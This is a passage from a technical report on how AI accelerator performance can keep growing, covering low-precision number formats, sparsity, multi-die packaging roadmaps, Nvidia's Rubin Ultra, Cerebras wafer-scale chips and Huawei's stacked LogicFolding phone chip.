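This is good evidence that 4-bit training can work at a substantial scale. It is weaker evidence for the largest models, which have many times more parameters. Nvidia also has an interest in the result because it sells the hardware. The company now lists 35 PFLOP/s as Rubin's rate for NVFP4 training. The rate for FP8 training is half that, and the rate for 16-bit training is about a ninth.

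### Below 4 bits

Designers could halve the length of numbers three times to go from 32 bits to 4, but only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1. Each would reduce the data by less than a factor of 2 because the scale factors also take up space. With half a bit of scale per number, the total would fall from 4.5 bits to 2.5 and then to 1.5, which is a reduction by factors of 1.8 and 1.7, or 3 overall. Larger blocks would cut the overhead, but each scale would then have to suit more numbers.

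Loss of accuracy is likely to stop the process earlier. A 2-bit number can take only four values, and a 1-bit number only two. Microsoft researchers have trained language models whose weights, the stored parameters, take only the values −1, 0 and 1. But the numbers multiplied by those weights still had 8 bits, so the saving was greater in memory than in arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues' main objection to using Huang's law as a forecast is that formats cannot plausibly keep getting shorter. Rubin adds no format shorter than FP4.

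Designers can still get more accuracy from the same number of bits. Dally proposes logarithmic numbers, which space their values by equal ratios. In his 4-bit examples, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for an integer one. Logarithms also make multiplication easy, because the chip only has to add them. To add the numbers themselves, the chip must first convert the logarithms back, which is hard, but Dally notes that it can leave most of that work until the end of a long sum. He also suggests choosing a format's range to minimize the total error, even if this means cutting off the few largest values. Such methods could make 4 bits good enough for work that now needs 8, which would double the output of a chip like Rubin for users who have to stay with FP8 today.

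### Sparsity on paper and in use

Many of the numbers in an AI model are close to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. In 2020 Nvidia added structured sparsity to its tensor cores. If at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, the chip skips two of them and runs twice as fast. The fixed pattern keeps the hardware simple, but a model rarely has its zeros in the right places, so developers have to set half of the weights to zero and retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy.

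Merritt writes that the method simplifies a model's weights without compromising its accuracy. Chu and colleagues disagree, reporting that accuracy losses, especially in short formats, kept adoption minimal. Chipmakers' later decisions support them. AMD stopped supporting structured sparsity for its 8-, 6- and 4-bit block-scaled formats to save silicon. Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's 2025 revision of Blackwell, has a dense FP4 rate 50% higher than Blackwell's but the same sparse rate. Without sparsity, Dally's 5,000-fold gain becomes 2,500-fold, which is more realistic for most users.

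Rubin has a new version of sparsity support, called adaptive compression, which Nvidia uses to advertise 50 PFLOP/s in FP4 instead of 35. The hardware detects zeros in the data while the model is running, so developers don't have to retrain the model. One use is in attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. Most of the resulting scores are very small, and Nvidia says the chip can pass only two of every four to the next stage.

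The speedup depends on how many zeros the data contains. It is at most 1.43 times (50 ÷ 35), and a calculation with few zeros gains almost nothing. Chu and colleagues expect the new method to be used more widely than the older one because it works automatically, but they also report that many engineers are sceptical and that the 50 PFLOP/s figure may be pure marketing. The 35 PFLOP/s figure is safer for comparisons.

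### How much further can specialisation go?

Designers can also increase a chip's AI performance by removing circuits that AI doesn't need. Blackwell Ultra is an extreme case. According to Nvidia's specifications, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs performs 1,080 PFLOP/s in dense FP4, 50% more than the 720 PFLOP/s of a Blackwell rack. But the rack's FP64 rate fell from 2,880 to 100 TFLOP/s, and its rate for 8-bit integers fell by a similar proportion. Scientific computing depends on FP64, and AMD's competing chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in that format, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

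Nvidia had little left to remove after that, and it restored most of the FP64 capacity on Rubin. Rubin CPX, a planned variant for reading long prompts, suggests that removing more would bring a modest gain. SemiAnalysis gives it 20 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 on a single compute die, 14% more than Rubin's 17.5 per die, and thinks Nvidia probably made room by cutting higher-precision units.

Dally's test chip allows a rough estimate of the upper limit, because it contains little besides 4-bit arithmetic and the memory that feeds it. In 0.153 mm² of TSMC's 5nm process, it performs 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle at up to 1.76 GHz, or 23.6 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. Copies of it covering 1,600 mm² would perform about 38,000 trillion operations per second. Blackwell reaches 10,000 trillion on about the same area and a closely related process, so there was still a good deal of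 room for improvement in 2024.

Rubin has achieved much of the gain available from specialisation. TSMC's figures suggest that moving to 3nm would make a typical chip 1.35 times as dense and the densest logic 1.56 times as dense. With gains in that range, the test chip would deliver 51,000 to 59,000 trillion operations per second in the same area. Rubin's 35,000 trillion is already 60 to 70% of that. The hypothetical 3nm chip would have no large shared cache or links to other GPUs, and it would probably need more power than anyone could supply. A better design might beat the test chip, but on this evidence another 1.5-fold gain per area from specialisation would be a very good result.

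Comparing Nvidia with AMD gives some further evidence that these gains can be made only once. When Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017, its best GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's. AMD added similar circuits in 2020, and by 2025 AMD's best GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. AMD's performance grew faster than Nvidia's over this period because AMD started without these circuits. Every large maker of AI chips has now added them.

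### The remaining opportunities

According to Merritt, Dally expects Huang's law to continue despite the diminishing gains from shrinking transistors. Dally's 2023 list of directions includes better number formats, sparsity in more places and with fewer values kept, arranging calculations so that data travels less, and improved circuits for memory and communication. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at past rates, even with the GPUs that Nvidia has announced, because many of the improvements, such as shorter number formats and multi-die packages, are short-term measures whose returns may soon diminish.

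Dally's numbers support the doubters more than his conclusion does. In 2024 he estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could raise hardware efficiency another tenfold. He put the past gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, with output rising further because chips also draw more power. If output rose only another tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, that growth would last a little over three years at the pace of Dally's 12-year comparison, and just under five at the 1.43-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. Counted from November 2024, it would end between early 2028 and the middle of 2029.

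Rubin has already delivered part of the tenfold gain Dally expects. Its FP4 output is 3.5 times Blackwell's, but it can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, so output per watt at full power has risen by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1. Part of that increase comes from the 3nm process, which isn't on Dally's list of three. A further gain of about five to seven times therefore remains, or somewhat more if the process accounts for much of the increase so far. Dally also expects a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient AI models, but that would reduce the computing a task needs without raising what a chip can do.

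## Can a chip gain computing by using more silicon?

Silicon area has the most room left to grow of the factors behind computing per package. Blackwell and Rubin each have about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon in two dies, and TSMC plans packages for 2028 with room for about ten dies of that size. More silicon adds computing even if transistors don't improve at all. But it uses more wafers, and the dies have to exchange data across the joints between them. Nvidia planned to go from two dies to four in 2027 but has reportedly dropped the plan because the package was too hard to manufacture.

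### Why makers don't just print larger dies

A lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can expose is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², which is called the reticle limit after the reticle, or mask, that holds the pattern. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in each direction, so a full rectangle needs a pattern of 104 × 132 mm, close to the most that a six-inch mask can hold. On High-NA EUV machines, the maximum is half as large, at 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

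Defects make large dies expensive even below the limit. If defects fall on the wafer at random, and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that work is:

**yield = exp(−area × defect density)**

With one defect per 1,000 mm², a plausible figure for a mature process:

- one die of 800 mm²: exp(−0.8) = 45%
- one die of 200 mm²: exp(−0.2) = 82%

Splitting the large die into four helps only if the small dies are tested before assembly, so that only the bad ones are thrown away. Without testing, the chance that all four work is 0.82⁴, or 45%, the same as for the large die. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm², of which 29 would work. It has room for about 306 dies of 200 mm², because small dies waste less space at the round edge, and 250 of those would work. That is enough for 62 packages of four, about twice as many as with the large die.

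The formula is too strict for GPUs, which can work despite many defects. An H100 die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 in use, so it can switch off faulty ones. This makes large dies more affordable, and Nvidia has kept its dies close to the reticle limit. AMD's MI300X of 2023 instead has eight compute dies of only about 115 mm² each, mounted on four larger dies that connect them to one another and to the memory. The package has 153 billion transistors, nearly twice as many as the H100. Google's Ironwood, a 2025 AI chip, has two compute dies, like Blackwell.

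### What the joint between two dies costs

An ordinary package connects its dies through a substrate, a small circuit board made of resin, whose wires are too coarse to carry the traffic between two halves of a processor. TSMC's method for AI chips, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), adds an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring. Compute dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on it, as All About Industries explains, and many short parallel wires connect them. The interposer can be a single sheet of silicon or, in a variant called CoWoS-L, a cheaper material with small silicon bridges embedded where two dies meet. Intel's competing method, EMIB, puts the bridges into the substrate and needs no interposer.

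Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two dies joined by a link called NV-HBI. The link carries 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the 1.8 terabytes per second the GPU has for its links to other GPUs. Rubin also uses NV-HBI, and software can treat the two dies in either product as one GPU. Google's software presents the two halves of an Ironwood chip as separate devices, so the programmer has to do more of the work of dividing a task.

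Even a good connection between two dies has less bandwidth than the wiring within each die. Wires in the middle layers of a die can be about 80 nm apart, so a single layer could carry some 400,000 of them across a 33 mm edge. The solder bumps that connect a die to its interposer are about 40 µm apart, so only 825 fit in a row along the same edge. Designers use many rows and send billions of bits per second through each bump, but a design still works best if most data stays on the die where it starts.

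The losses in energy and time are smaller. The targets in UCIe, an open industry standard for such links, are about 0.3 picojoules per bit and a delay of less than 2 nanoseconds. Blackwell's link carries 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, per second, so at 0.3 picojoules per bit it would draw 24 watts, about 2% of the GPU's power. The delay would be up to four clock cycles, plus the time to cross the second die. Sending the same traffic between two packages on a circuit board, at a typical 5 picojoules per bit, would take 400 watts. This difference in power is the main technical argument for putting more dies into one package instead of buying more packages.

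### How large packages can become

Makers give the size of a package as the area of its interposer, in multiples of the reticle limit. 快科技's *良率99% 台积电5.5倍光罩CoWoS封装技术量产* (2026) puts TSMC's 2016 version of CoWoS at 1.6 reticles and the last version before the current one at 3.3. The newest roadmap (TSMC, 2026) goes from 5.5 reticles to more than 14 in three years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* adds the step planned for 2027.

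| Interposer size | Area | HBM stacks | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | 4,700 mm² | up to 12 | 2026 |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,200 mm² | 12 | 2027 |
| 14 reticles | 12,000 mm² | 20 | 2028 |
| More than 14 reticles | Over 12,000 mm² | up to 24 | 2029 |

Memory takes up part of this area. TSMC expects the 14-reticle version to hold about ten large compute dies, five times as many as Rubin has.

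Intel expects its EMIB-T packages to exceed 8 reticles in 2026 and 12 by 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). But Focus Taiwan mentions reports that EMIB-T yields about 90%, while TSMC reports 98 to 99% at 5.5 reticles. The difference is expensive because a package that fails after assembly can waste all its working dies and memory.

TSMC also says that a package of 2029 could have 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package of 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, the increase comes from using 24 compute dies instead of two and from a fourfold gain in density from N7 to A14. This overstates the gain, because Nvidia had already moved past N7 by 2024. Blackwell's process is closely related to N5, and a typical chip becomes only 1.79 times as dense from N5 to A14, which lowers the gain to 21 times.

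Half of the 24 dies would also sit on top of the other half. Tom's Hardware warns that the lower die in such a stack may overheat, and that many designs therefore use it for cache. With 12 compute dies in a single layer, the package would have about 11 times as many transistors as Blackwell. On a logarithmic scale, three quarters of that growth would come from area and one quarter from density. Elevenfold growth in five years would still be a doubling every year and a half, but it depends on someone building the package and enough customers being able to pay for it. Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s.

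### The four-die Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's plans for 2027 were the first large test of this roadmap. In March 2025 the company announced Rubin Ultra, a GPU planned for the second half of 2027 with four reticle-sized compute dies and 16 HBM stacks in one package. Nvidia promised 100 PFLOP/s in FP4, twice the 50 it advertised for Rubin, so the entire gain was to come from doubling the number of dies.

The first reports that Nvidia would scale back Rubin Ultra came from Taiwan. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* cites the newspaper Ctee, which reported that Nvidia would return to two dies per package because a larger package might warp and lower the yield. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* also mentions heat. At the end of June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version over "manufacturing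 execution concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relayed this as unofficial information and added that connecting four dies of this size is a tremendous engineering challenge, and that cooling them along with 16 memory stacks is hard and costly.

Warping gets worse with size because the resin substrate shrinks more than the silicon as they cool, and the mismatch grows with distance from the centre. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree of warming, and the substrate by about 15 millionths. The two are joined with hot solder and then cool by about 200 degrees. The resulting mismatch is 0.08 mm at the edge of a 5.5-reticle interposer, about 34 mm from the centre, and 0.13 mm at the edge of a 14-reticle one. The stress bends the package, and connections can crack or fail to form.

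TSMC's yield of 98% or more at 5.5 reticles is consistent with the reports, because the four-die package wouldn't have fitted on an interposer of that size. Four dies of 800 mm² each and 16 memory stacks of at least 110 mm² each take up almost 5,000 mm² without gaps, more than the interposer's 4,700 mm². A single interposer for Rubin Ultra would have needed to be closer to 9.5 reticles, a size TSMC doesn't plan to produce until 2027.

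Zuhair writes that computing performance won't fall at all, while Tom's Hardware expects the new Rubin Ultra to be about half as powerful as the original. Both can be right, because in the Taiwanese version Nvidia puts two packages with two dies each on a board. The board keeps its four dies and 16 memory stacks, but each package has only half of them. Computing per package would then barely grow from Rubin to Rubin Ultra, apart from whatever Nvidia gains by tuning the design.

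Nvidia has not publicly confirmed the change. Its best-known response, "Our roadmap is intact", was about a different report, published by SemiAnalysis in early July, that Kyber, the rack designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware received the statement when it asked about this delay, but could not establish whether Nvidia meant its original roadmap or a revised one (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang later promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems but did not address the delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

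Kyber's problems matter because a larger rack was the obvious way to make up for smaller packages. Kyber replaces cables with a single circuit board, 78 layers thick and close to a square metre in area, which manufacturers reportedly can't yet make reliably. Splitting a processor across more packages therefore moved some of the difficulty from the package to the rack.

Later news about Rubin Ultra has mostly concerned its memory. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reports that Nvidia tested at least three versions, some with less memory than it had announced, partly because it may not be able to buy enough memory. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight.

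Nvidia may return to a four-die design in 2028. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific simulation with more than 50,000 cores. Rubin has 28,672 cores on two dies, so Rubin HPC would need four dies if each held the same number of cores. It might need fewer if smaller tensor cores left room for more ordinary cores on each die. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* describes a design with several dies as likely but notes that Nvidia hasn't confirmed the layout.

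### Using a whole wafer

The American company Cerebras avoids most of the assembly by not cutting the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3, announced in 2024, is a single square of silicon 215 mm on a side (46,225 mm²). It has 4 trillion transistors, 12 times as many as Rubin. The reticle limit still applies to each exposure, so TSMC prints 84 identical rectangles and then adds wires across the narrow strips between them, where a saw would normally cut.

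At one defect per 1,000 mm², such a chip would have about 46 defects, and the chance of having none is roughly one in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore designs the chip to work despite defects. The wafer holds about 970,000 tiny cores in a grid, and the company uses 900,000 of them. If a core doesn't work, spare connections route data around it to a working neighbour, so software can still treat the cores as a regular grid. Each core takes up just under 0.05 mm², so 46 defects would disable little more than 2 mm². On an H100, one defect can disable a streaming multiprocessor of more than 5 mm².

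But the design leaves no room for HBM beside the cores, so the WSE-3 relies on 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread across the wafer, while Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At 16 bits per parameter, 44 gigabytes can hold a model with 22 billion parameters. Larger models have to be split across several wafers or fed in from outside through comparatively slow links. The complete system draws about 23 kilowatts and needs its own power and cooling equipment.

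The SRAM also leaves less space for arithmetic. Each WSE-3 core does eight 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle at about 1.1 GHz, which comes to 16 PFLOP/s for the wafer. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s, which assumes sparsity. A Blackwell GPU reaches 2.5 PFLOP/s, so the WSE-3 is about six times as fast with 29 times the silicon. Its advantage is larger on tasks limited by memory speed, because each core has its data next to it.

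TSMC is developing a different kind of wafer-sized product, SoW-X ("system on wafer"). It joins separate dies on a wafer-sized base, so a maker can test each die before assembly and include HBM. At 40 reticles, it would cover about 34,000 mm². TSMC unveiled it alongside A14 in 2025, as Converge Digest reported. TSMC first planned production for 2027 but now expects it in 2029. SoW-X avoids the main weakness of Cerebras's approach, but it brings back the problem of assembling many dies, on a larger scale than in the package that Nvidia reportedly abandoned.

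### Competition for wafers and packaging

A larger package does more computing, but each square millimetre of its silicon does no more than before. The 64 reticle-sized dies on a wafer can make 32 two-die GPUs or 16 four-die GPUs, before losses to defects, and the total computing is the same either way. Customers gain from faster and more efficient links inside the package. The world's supply of computing grows only if foundries process more wafers or get more computing out of each one. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2nm capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028.

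Packaging is a second bottleneck. TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, said in August 2026 that the company had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years but still hadn't fully met demand, according to TrendForce. He also expected shortages of memory and of the insulating film used in substrates.

Large packages make poor use of this capacity because TSMC builds them on round wafers. A square interposer of 14 reticles measures about 110 mm on a side, and only three fit on a wafer, covering half of it. 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, puts the share of the wafer in use at about 45% and expects rectangular panels to raise it above 80%. But the first panels are to measure 310 mm on a side, so each would hold only four of the 110 mm squares, again about half its area. Oblong interposers or larger panels would do better. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC says panel packaging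 won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*, reports that TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors.

Larger packages could also absorb most of the new capacity. 黃 expects TSMC to process 120,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027, an increase of about 67%. Going from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles increases the area of each package by 73%, so if every customer moved to the larger size, TSMC would ship slightly fewer packages than before.

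## Can stacking circuits raise density without smaller transistors?

Stacking a second layer of circuits on top of the first lets a package hold more silicon without getting wider. Huawei did this in a phone chip that went on sale in September 2026. The chip has about 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than its predecessor, though its transistors are no smaller. Its density per square millimetre of silicon, counting both layers, is 23% lower. In the identity for computing per package, a second layer therefore counts as extra silicon area, not higher density.

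### How hybrid bonding works

Makers have stacked dies for years with tiny balls of solder between them. The balls melt during assembly and can merge if they are too close together, so they usually sit tens of micrometres apart. Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper and needs no solder. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, compares it to welding in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). The main steps are:

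1. The maker covers each wafer with insulating oxide, sets copper pads into it and polishes the surface until it is almost perfectly flat, with the copper very slightly lower than the oxide.
2. A machine aligns the two wafers face to face and presses them together.
3. Slow heating creates chemical bonds between the oxide layers. The copper expands, so facing pads touch and fuse into continuous metal.
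4. The maker grinds one wafer thin, so that vertical wires through its silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), can connect the stack to the package.

A maker can bond two whole wafers or place single dies on a wafer. Single dies can be tested first so that bad ones are left out, and the two layers can differ in size. But machines that place dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, according to He Tingbo. Machines that bond whole wafers start from lithography standards, where errors are a few nanometres, so the finest contacts need whole wafers.

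### What the spacing of the contacts allows

Reducing the spacing between contacts from 10 µm to 1 µm fits a hundred times as many in the same area, because the number grows with the square of the reduction.

| Contact spacing | Contacts per mm² | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 40 µm | 625 | Solder bumps between a die and its interposer |
| 9 µm | 12,000 | Intel's Foveros Direct |
| 6 µm | 28,000 | TSMC's SoIC |
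| 1.5 µm | 440,000 | Huawei's 2026 phone chip |
| 1 µm | 1 million | Huawei's 2027 phone chip, in testing |
| 0.72 µm | 1.9 million | Huawei's goal within three years |
| 0.4 µm | 6.3 million | Research record |

About 10,000 contacts per square millimetre are enough to put a whole cache on a separate layer. A processor usually reads a cache in lines of 64 bytes, which takes 512 wires. Writing takes another 512, and addresses need some more.

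Splitting a single circuit block is much harder. A square millimetre of logic contains millions of gates, each wired to several others, and a cut through the block breaks many of these wires. If contacts between the layers are scarce, a signal has to run sideways to reach one and then back on the other layer, which adds wire that stacking was meant to remove. Huawei's engineers compared designs and found that a contact spacing of 1.5 µm works well and 1 µm works better. At 0.72 µm, the contacts would be as close together as the wires in the top layer of a typical logic process, so each wire could continue straight into the other die.

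Most stacked products sold so far keep each unit whole on one die. AMD's V-Cache, which Brunion and colleagues call a commercial success, places an extra die of SRAM above or below a processor and triples its largest cache. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the compute dies in AMD's MI350X, an AI chip, sit on base dies that contain cache, external connections and the network between the compute dies. TSMC, whose version of hybrid bonding is called SoIC, plans to reduce the spacing between contacts from 6 to 4.5 µm for products around 2030. That would fit 78% more contacts in the same area, but the spacing would still be too coarse to split most blocks between dies. Reports also describe a 3D design for Feynman, the GPU that Nvidia plans for 2028.

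### Imec's CMOS 2.0

Imec wants to split circuits much more finely, in a proposal called CMOS 2.0. At present one process has to suit every circuit on a die. Brunion and colleagues point out that designers size transistors for the few paths that limit speed, which makes them larger and less efficient than most gates need. Caches and long-distance links would also work better with different transistors and wiring. In CMOS 2.0 each kind of circuit could have its own layer, and the proposal lists four ways to divide a chip:

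- efficient, densely packed gates on one layer and fast, powerful ones on another
- gates that compute on one layer and flip-flops that hold the results on another
- the network that carries data across the chip on a layer of its own
- SRAM cells on one layer and the circuits that read and write them on another

Brunion and colleagues cite a design study that split the logic of a many-core processor between two layers. This made the wires much shorter and let the cores reach many memory banks in a single clock cycle.

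Such fine divisions need whole-wafer bonding, which requires the two layers to have the same area. If one kind of circuit needs less room than the other, the maker pays for unused silicon. Brunion and colleagues also warn that dense stacks could have severe problems with heat and power.

### Huawei's LogicFolding

Huawei has more to gain from stacking than TSMC's customers do, because its chipmaker, SMIC, has to shrink transistors without EUV machines. Huawei's He Tingbo presented its stacking method, LogicFolding, in May 2026 as part of what she calls the tau scaling law. Tau (τ) is the time a signal takes to travel through a circuit. Under the law, designers should keep reducing tau at every level, from transistors to whole systems, even if transistors stop shrinking.

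The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei's papers call the Kirin 2026. It has two dies with contacts 1.5 µm apart, which Huawei made with 40nm-generation tools. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes photographs of both dies by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights. Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm². That area has room for 54 million contacts at 1.5 µm spacing, which fits Huawei's count of more than 50 million. More than 5 million of them carry signals, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026).

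Huawei says density rose from about 155 to 238 MTr/mm². It first described this as a 55% gain, but in November gave 53.5%, which matches those figures. The new density is measured over the chip's footprint. Measured over the silicon area of both layers, it is 119 MTr/mm². A second layer as dense as the old chip would have raised the footprint density to 310 MTr/mm², so stacking achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

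Part of the shortfall comes from the lower die. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes a teardown by Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel. According to the teardown, SMIC made the upper die on its N+3 process, like the previous chip, and the lower die on the older N+2. By Bohr's formula, N+2's logic cells are 18% less dense than N+3's. About 80,000 TSVs also pass through the lower die and take up 8% of its area. Together, the older process and the TSVs would reduce the lower die's contribution from 155 to about 117 MTr/mm², still well above the 83 that Huawei's figures imply. Circuits for outside connections have few transistors for their area and may account for much of the remaining difference.

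The teardown also raised the question of how much logic Huawei has folded. The lower die is mostly cache and outside connections (full headline of Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*), which makes the chip look like a version of AMD's stacked cache. But Bùi writes that each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units are on the upper die, and the core's two innermost caches are directly below the circuits that load and store data. Huawei's division is finer than AMD's, in which the added die extends an outer cache, but it is still closer to separating memory from logic than to spreading the gates of one circuit over two layers.

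### The power measurements

He Tingbo reported that most of the Kirin 9050 Pro ran cooler than its single-layer predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. She compared the two chips first with each block doing the same work as in the older chip and then at full speed. Stacking would be expected to make a chip hotter, since two layers of circuits have to lose their heat through one surface.

| Block | Power, same work | Power per mm² of footprint, same work | Performance at full speed |
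|---|---|---|---|
| Neural unit (NPU) | −66% | −73% | +141% |
| GPU | −58% | lower | +42% |
| CPU performance core | −41% | lower, by the least of these three | +18% |
| Signal processor (DSP) | −25% | +24% | – |

The signal processor is the exception because its footprint shrank by 40% but its power fell by only 25%, so each square millimetre had to shed about 25% more heat (0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25). In test chips of the 2027 version, power is down 47% and power density is below that of the original flat design. The neural unit, GPU and CPU core also exceed the old chip's power density at full load.

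He Tingbo's first explanation is shorter wires. About 90% of a phone chip's power in daily use goes into switching, and most of that into charging and discharging wires. That power depends on three factors:

**switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate**

A signal that had to cross hundreds of micrometres can now drop a few micrometres to the other die. Wires on the folded paths became 20% shorter in typical cores, and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. In one block, Huawei also used 19,000 buffers to pass on the clock signal, down from 43,600.

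Her second explanation, lower voltage, matters more for the neural unit. The old unit had one large core and two small ones, while the new one has four large cores. These share the work, so each can run more slowly, and slower circuits need less voltage. At equal throughput, the clock rate fell by 63% and the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. The energy per operation then breaks down as follows:

- lower voltage: (0.55 ÷ 0.85)² = 0.42
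- everything else: 0.34 ÷ 0.42 = 0.81

The lower voltage alone would have reduced power by 58%. The other changes, including shorter wires, cut the remaining power by 19%, close to the 20% reduction in typical wire length. On a logarithmic scale, voltage accounts for about four fifths of the saving.

The additional cores also needed much more silicon. Power fell to 34% and power density to 27%, so the neural unit's footprint must have grown by about a quarter (0.34 ÷ 0.27 = 1.26). With two layers, the unit has about 2.5 times the silicon of the old one and does 2.4 times the work at full speed, so its output per area of silicon hardly changed. A company able to make a larger flat die could have built the same four cores side by side and gained most of the same power saving.

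The CPU core benefits from folding more directly, because it works through one sequence of instructions and can't spread them over many copies of itself. Shorter wires let signals arrive sooner, so the core needs less voltage to run at a given speed. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Together with a 9% lower clock rate, this should cut power by 39%, close to the 41% that Huawei measured.

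### Independent tests

Geekerwan's measurements support the claim about the CPU. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) reports that the new chip's CPU used over 30% less power than the old one's at the same clock rate. The lower voltage alone would cut power by 33%. In games, the chip performed about as well as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite while using less power.

The gain in speed was smaller. These are early scores in Geekbench 7, a standard processor test:

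| Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Dimensity 9400 (MediaTek) | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| A19 Pro (Apple) | 3,421 | 10,099 |

One core became 14% faster, little more than the 12.7% increase in its top clock rate. Apple's core is still almost twice as fast. The test program wasn't adapted to Huawei's operating system, which limited the clock rate, and 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even so, folding hasn't removed the disadvantage of older transistors. The research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, estimates that folding narrowed Huawei's gap to Apple from about four years to three.

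The results for the neural unit and GPU depend more on Huawei's own data and vary considerably with the choice of test. The 58% energy saving He Tingbo reported for the GPU comes from the most demanding frame of one game. That saving would mean 2.4 times the work for the same energy, whereas Huawei reported a 45% gain in GPU efficiency in its November summary.

### Yield, cost and heat

The Kirin 9050 Pro uses 241 mm² of silicon. Its predecessor's die measured about 140 mm² according to STEEL Team and colleagues, and IT之家 gives 122 mm² for a related version, the 9030S. Huawei therefore needs 1.7 to 2 times as much silicon per chip and must also bond the dies together. Using an older process for one of the dies offsets some of the cost.

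Bonding whole wafers also wastes good dies, because a good die can land on a bad one. If any defect ruins a die, a stack of two 120 mm² dies has the same yield as a single 241 mm² die. That yield is 79% with one defect per 1,000 mm² and 30% with five, which a difficult process could well have. The contacts seem to be less of a problem. A longform.social summary of Huawei's paper gives them a yield of almost 100%, because spare connections replace faulty ones.

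So far Huawei has put the chip only in its most expensive phones. An analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that too few finished packages work. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged before the October launch that the company still faces constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). He has since said that more models will use folded chips.

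Both problems would be harder to solve for AI chips. Two bonded dies of 800 mm² each would have a yield of 20% at one defect per 1,000 mm², although makers can salvage some defective chips by switching off the faulty parts. Makers could also test dies individually before bonding them, but the contacts would then have to be coarser.

He Tingbo argues that the temperature of individual transistors matters more than total power. The lower die runs only a few degrees warmer than the upper one, and Huawei's design tools avoid placing one hot circuit above another. This is a reasonable answer for a phone, whose neural unit works at full speed only in short bursts, but data-centre GPUs run under heavy load for weeks. If a GPU's two compute dies were stacked in the footprint of one, each square millimetre would have to lose 1.6 times as much heat as before, even if energy per operation fell by 19%,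 as it did in the neural unit when the effect of lower voltage is excluded.

Lowering the voltage would solve this, but each square millimetre of silicon would then do less work. The neural unit's figures suggest the rough size of the trade-off. At full speed it runs at 0.7 volts and does 2.4 times as much work as at the lower voltage, but by the switching formula it uses about a third more energy per unit of work. Operators with plenty of chips and little electricity would prefer the lower voltage, while those who can't get enough chips would rather run each one fast.

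### Is it a new law?

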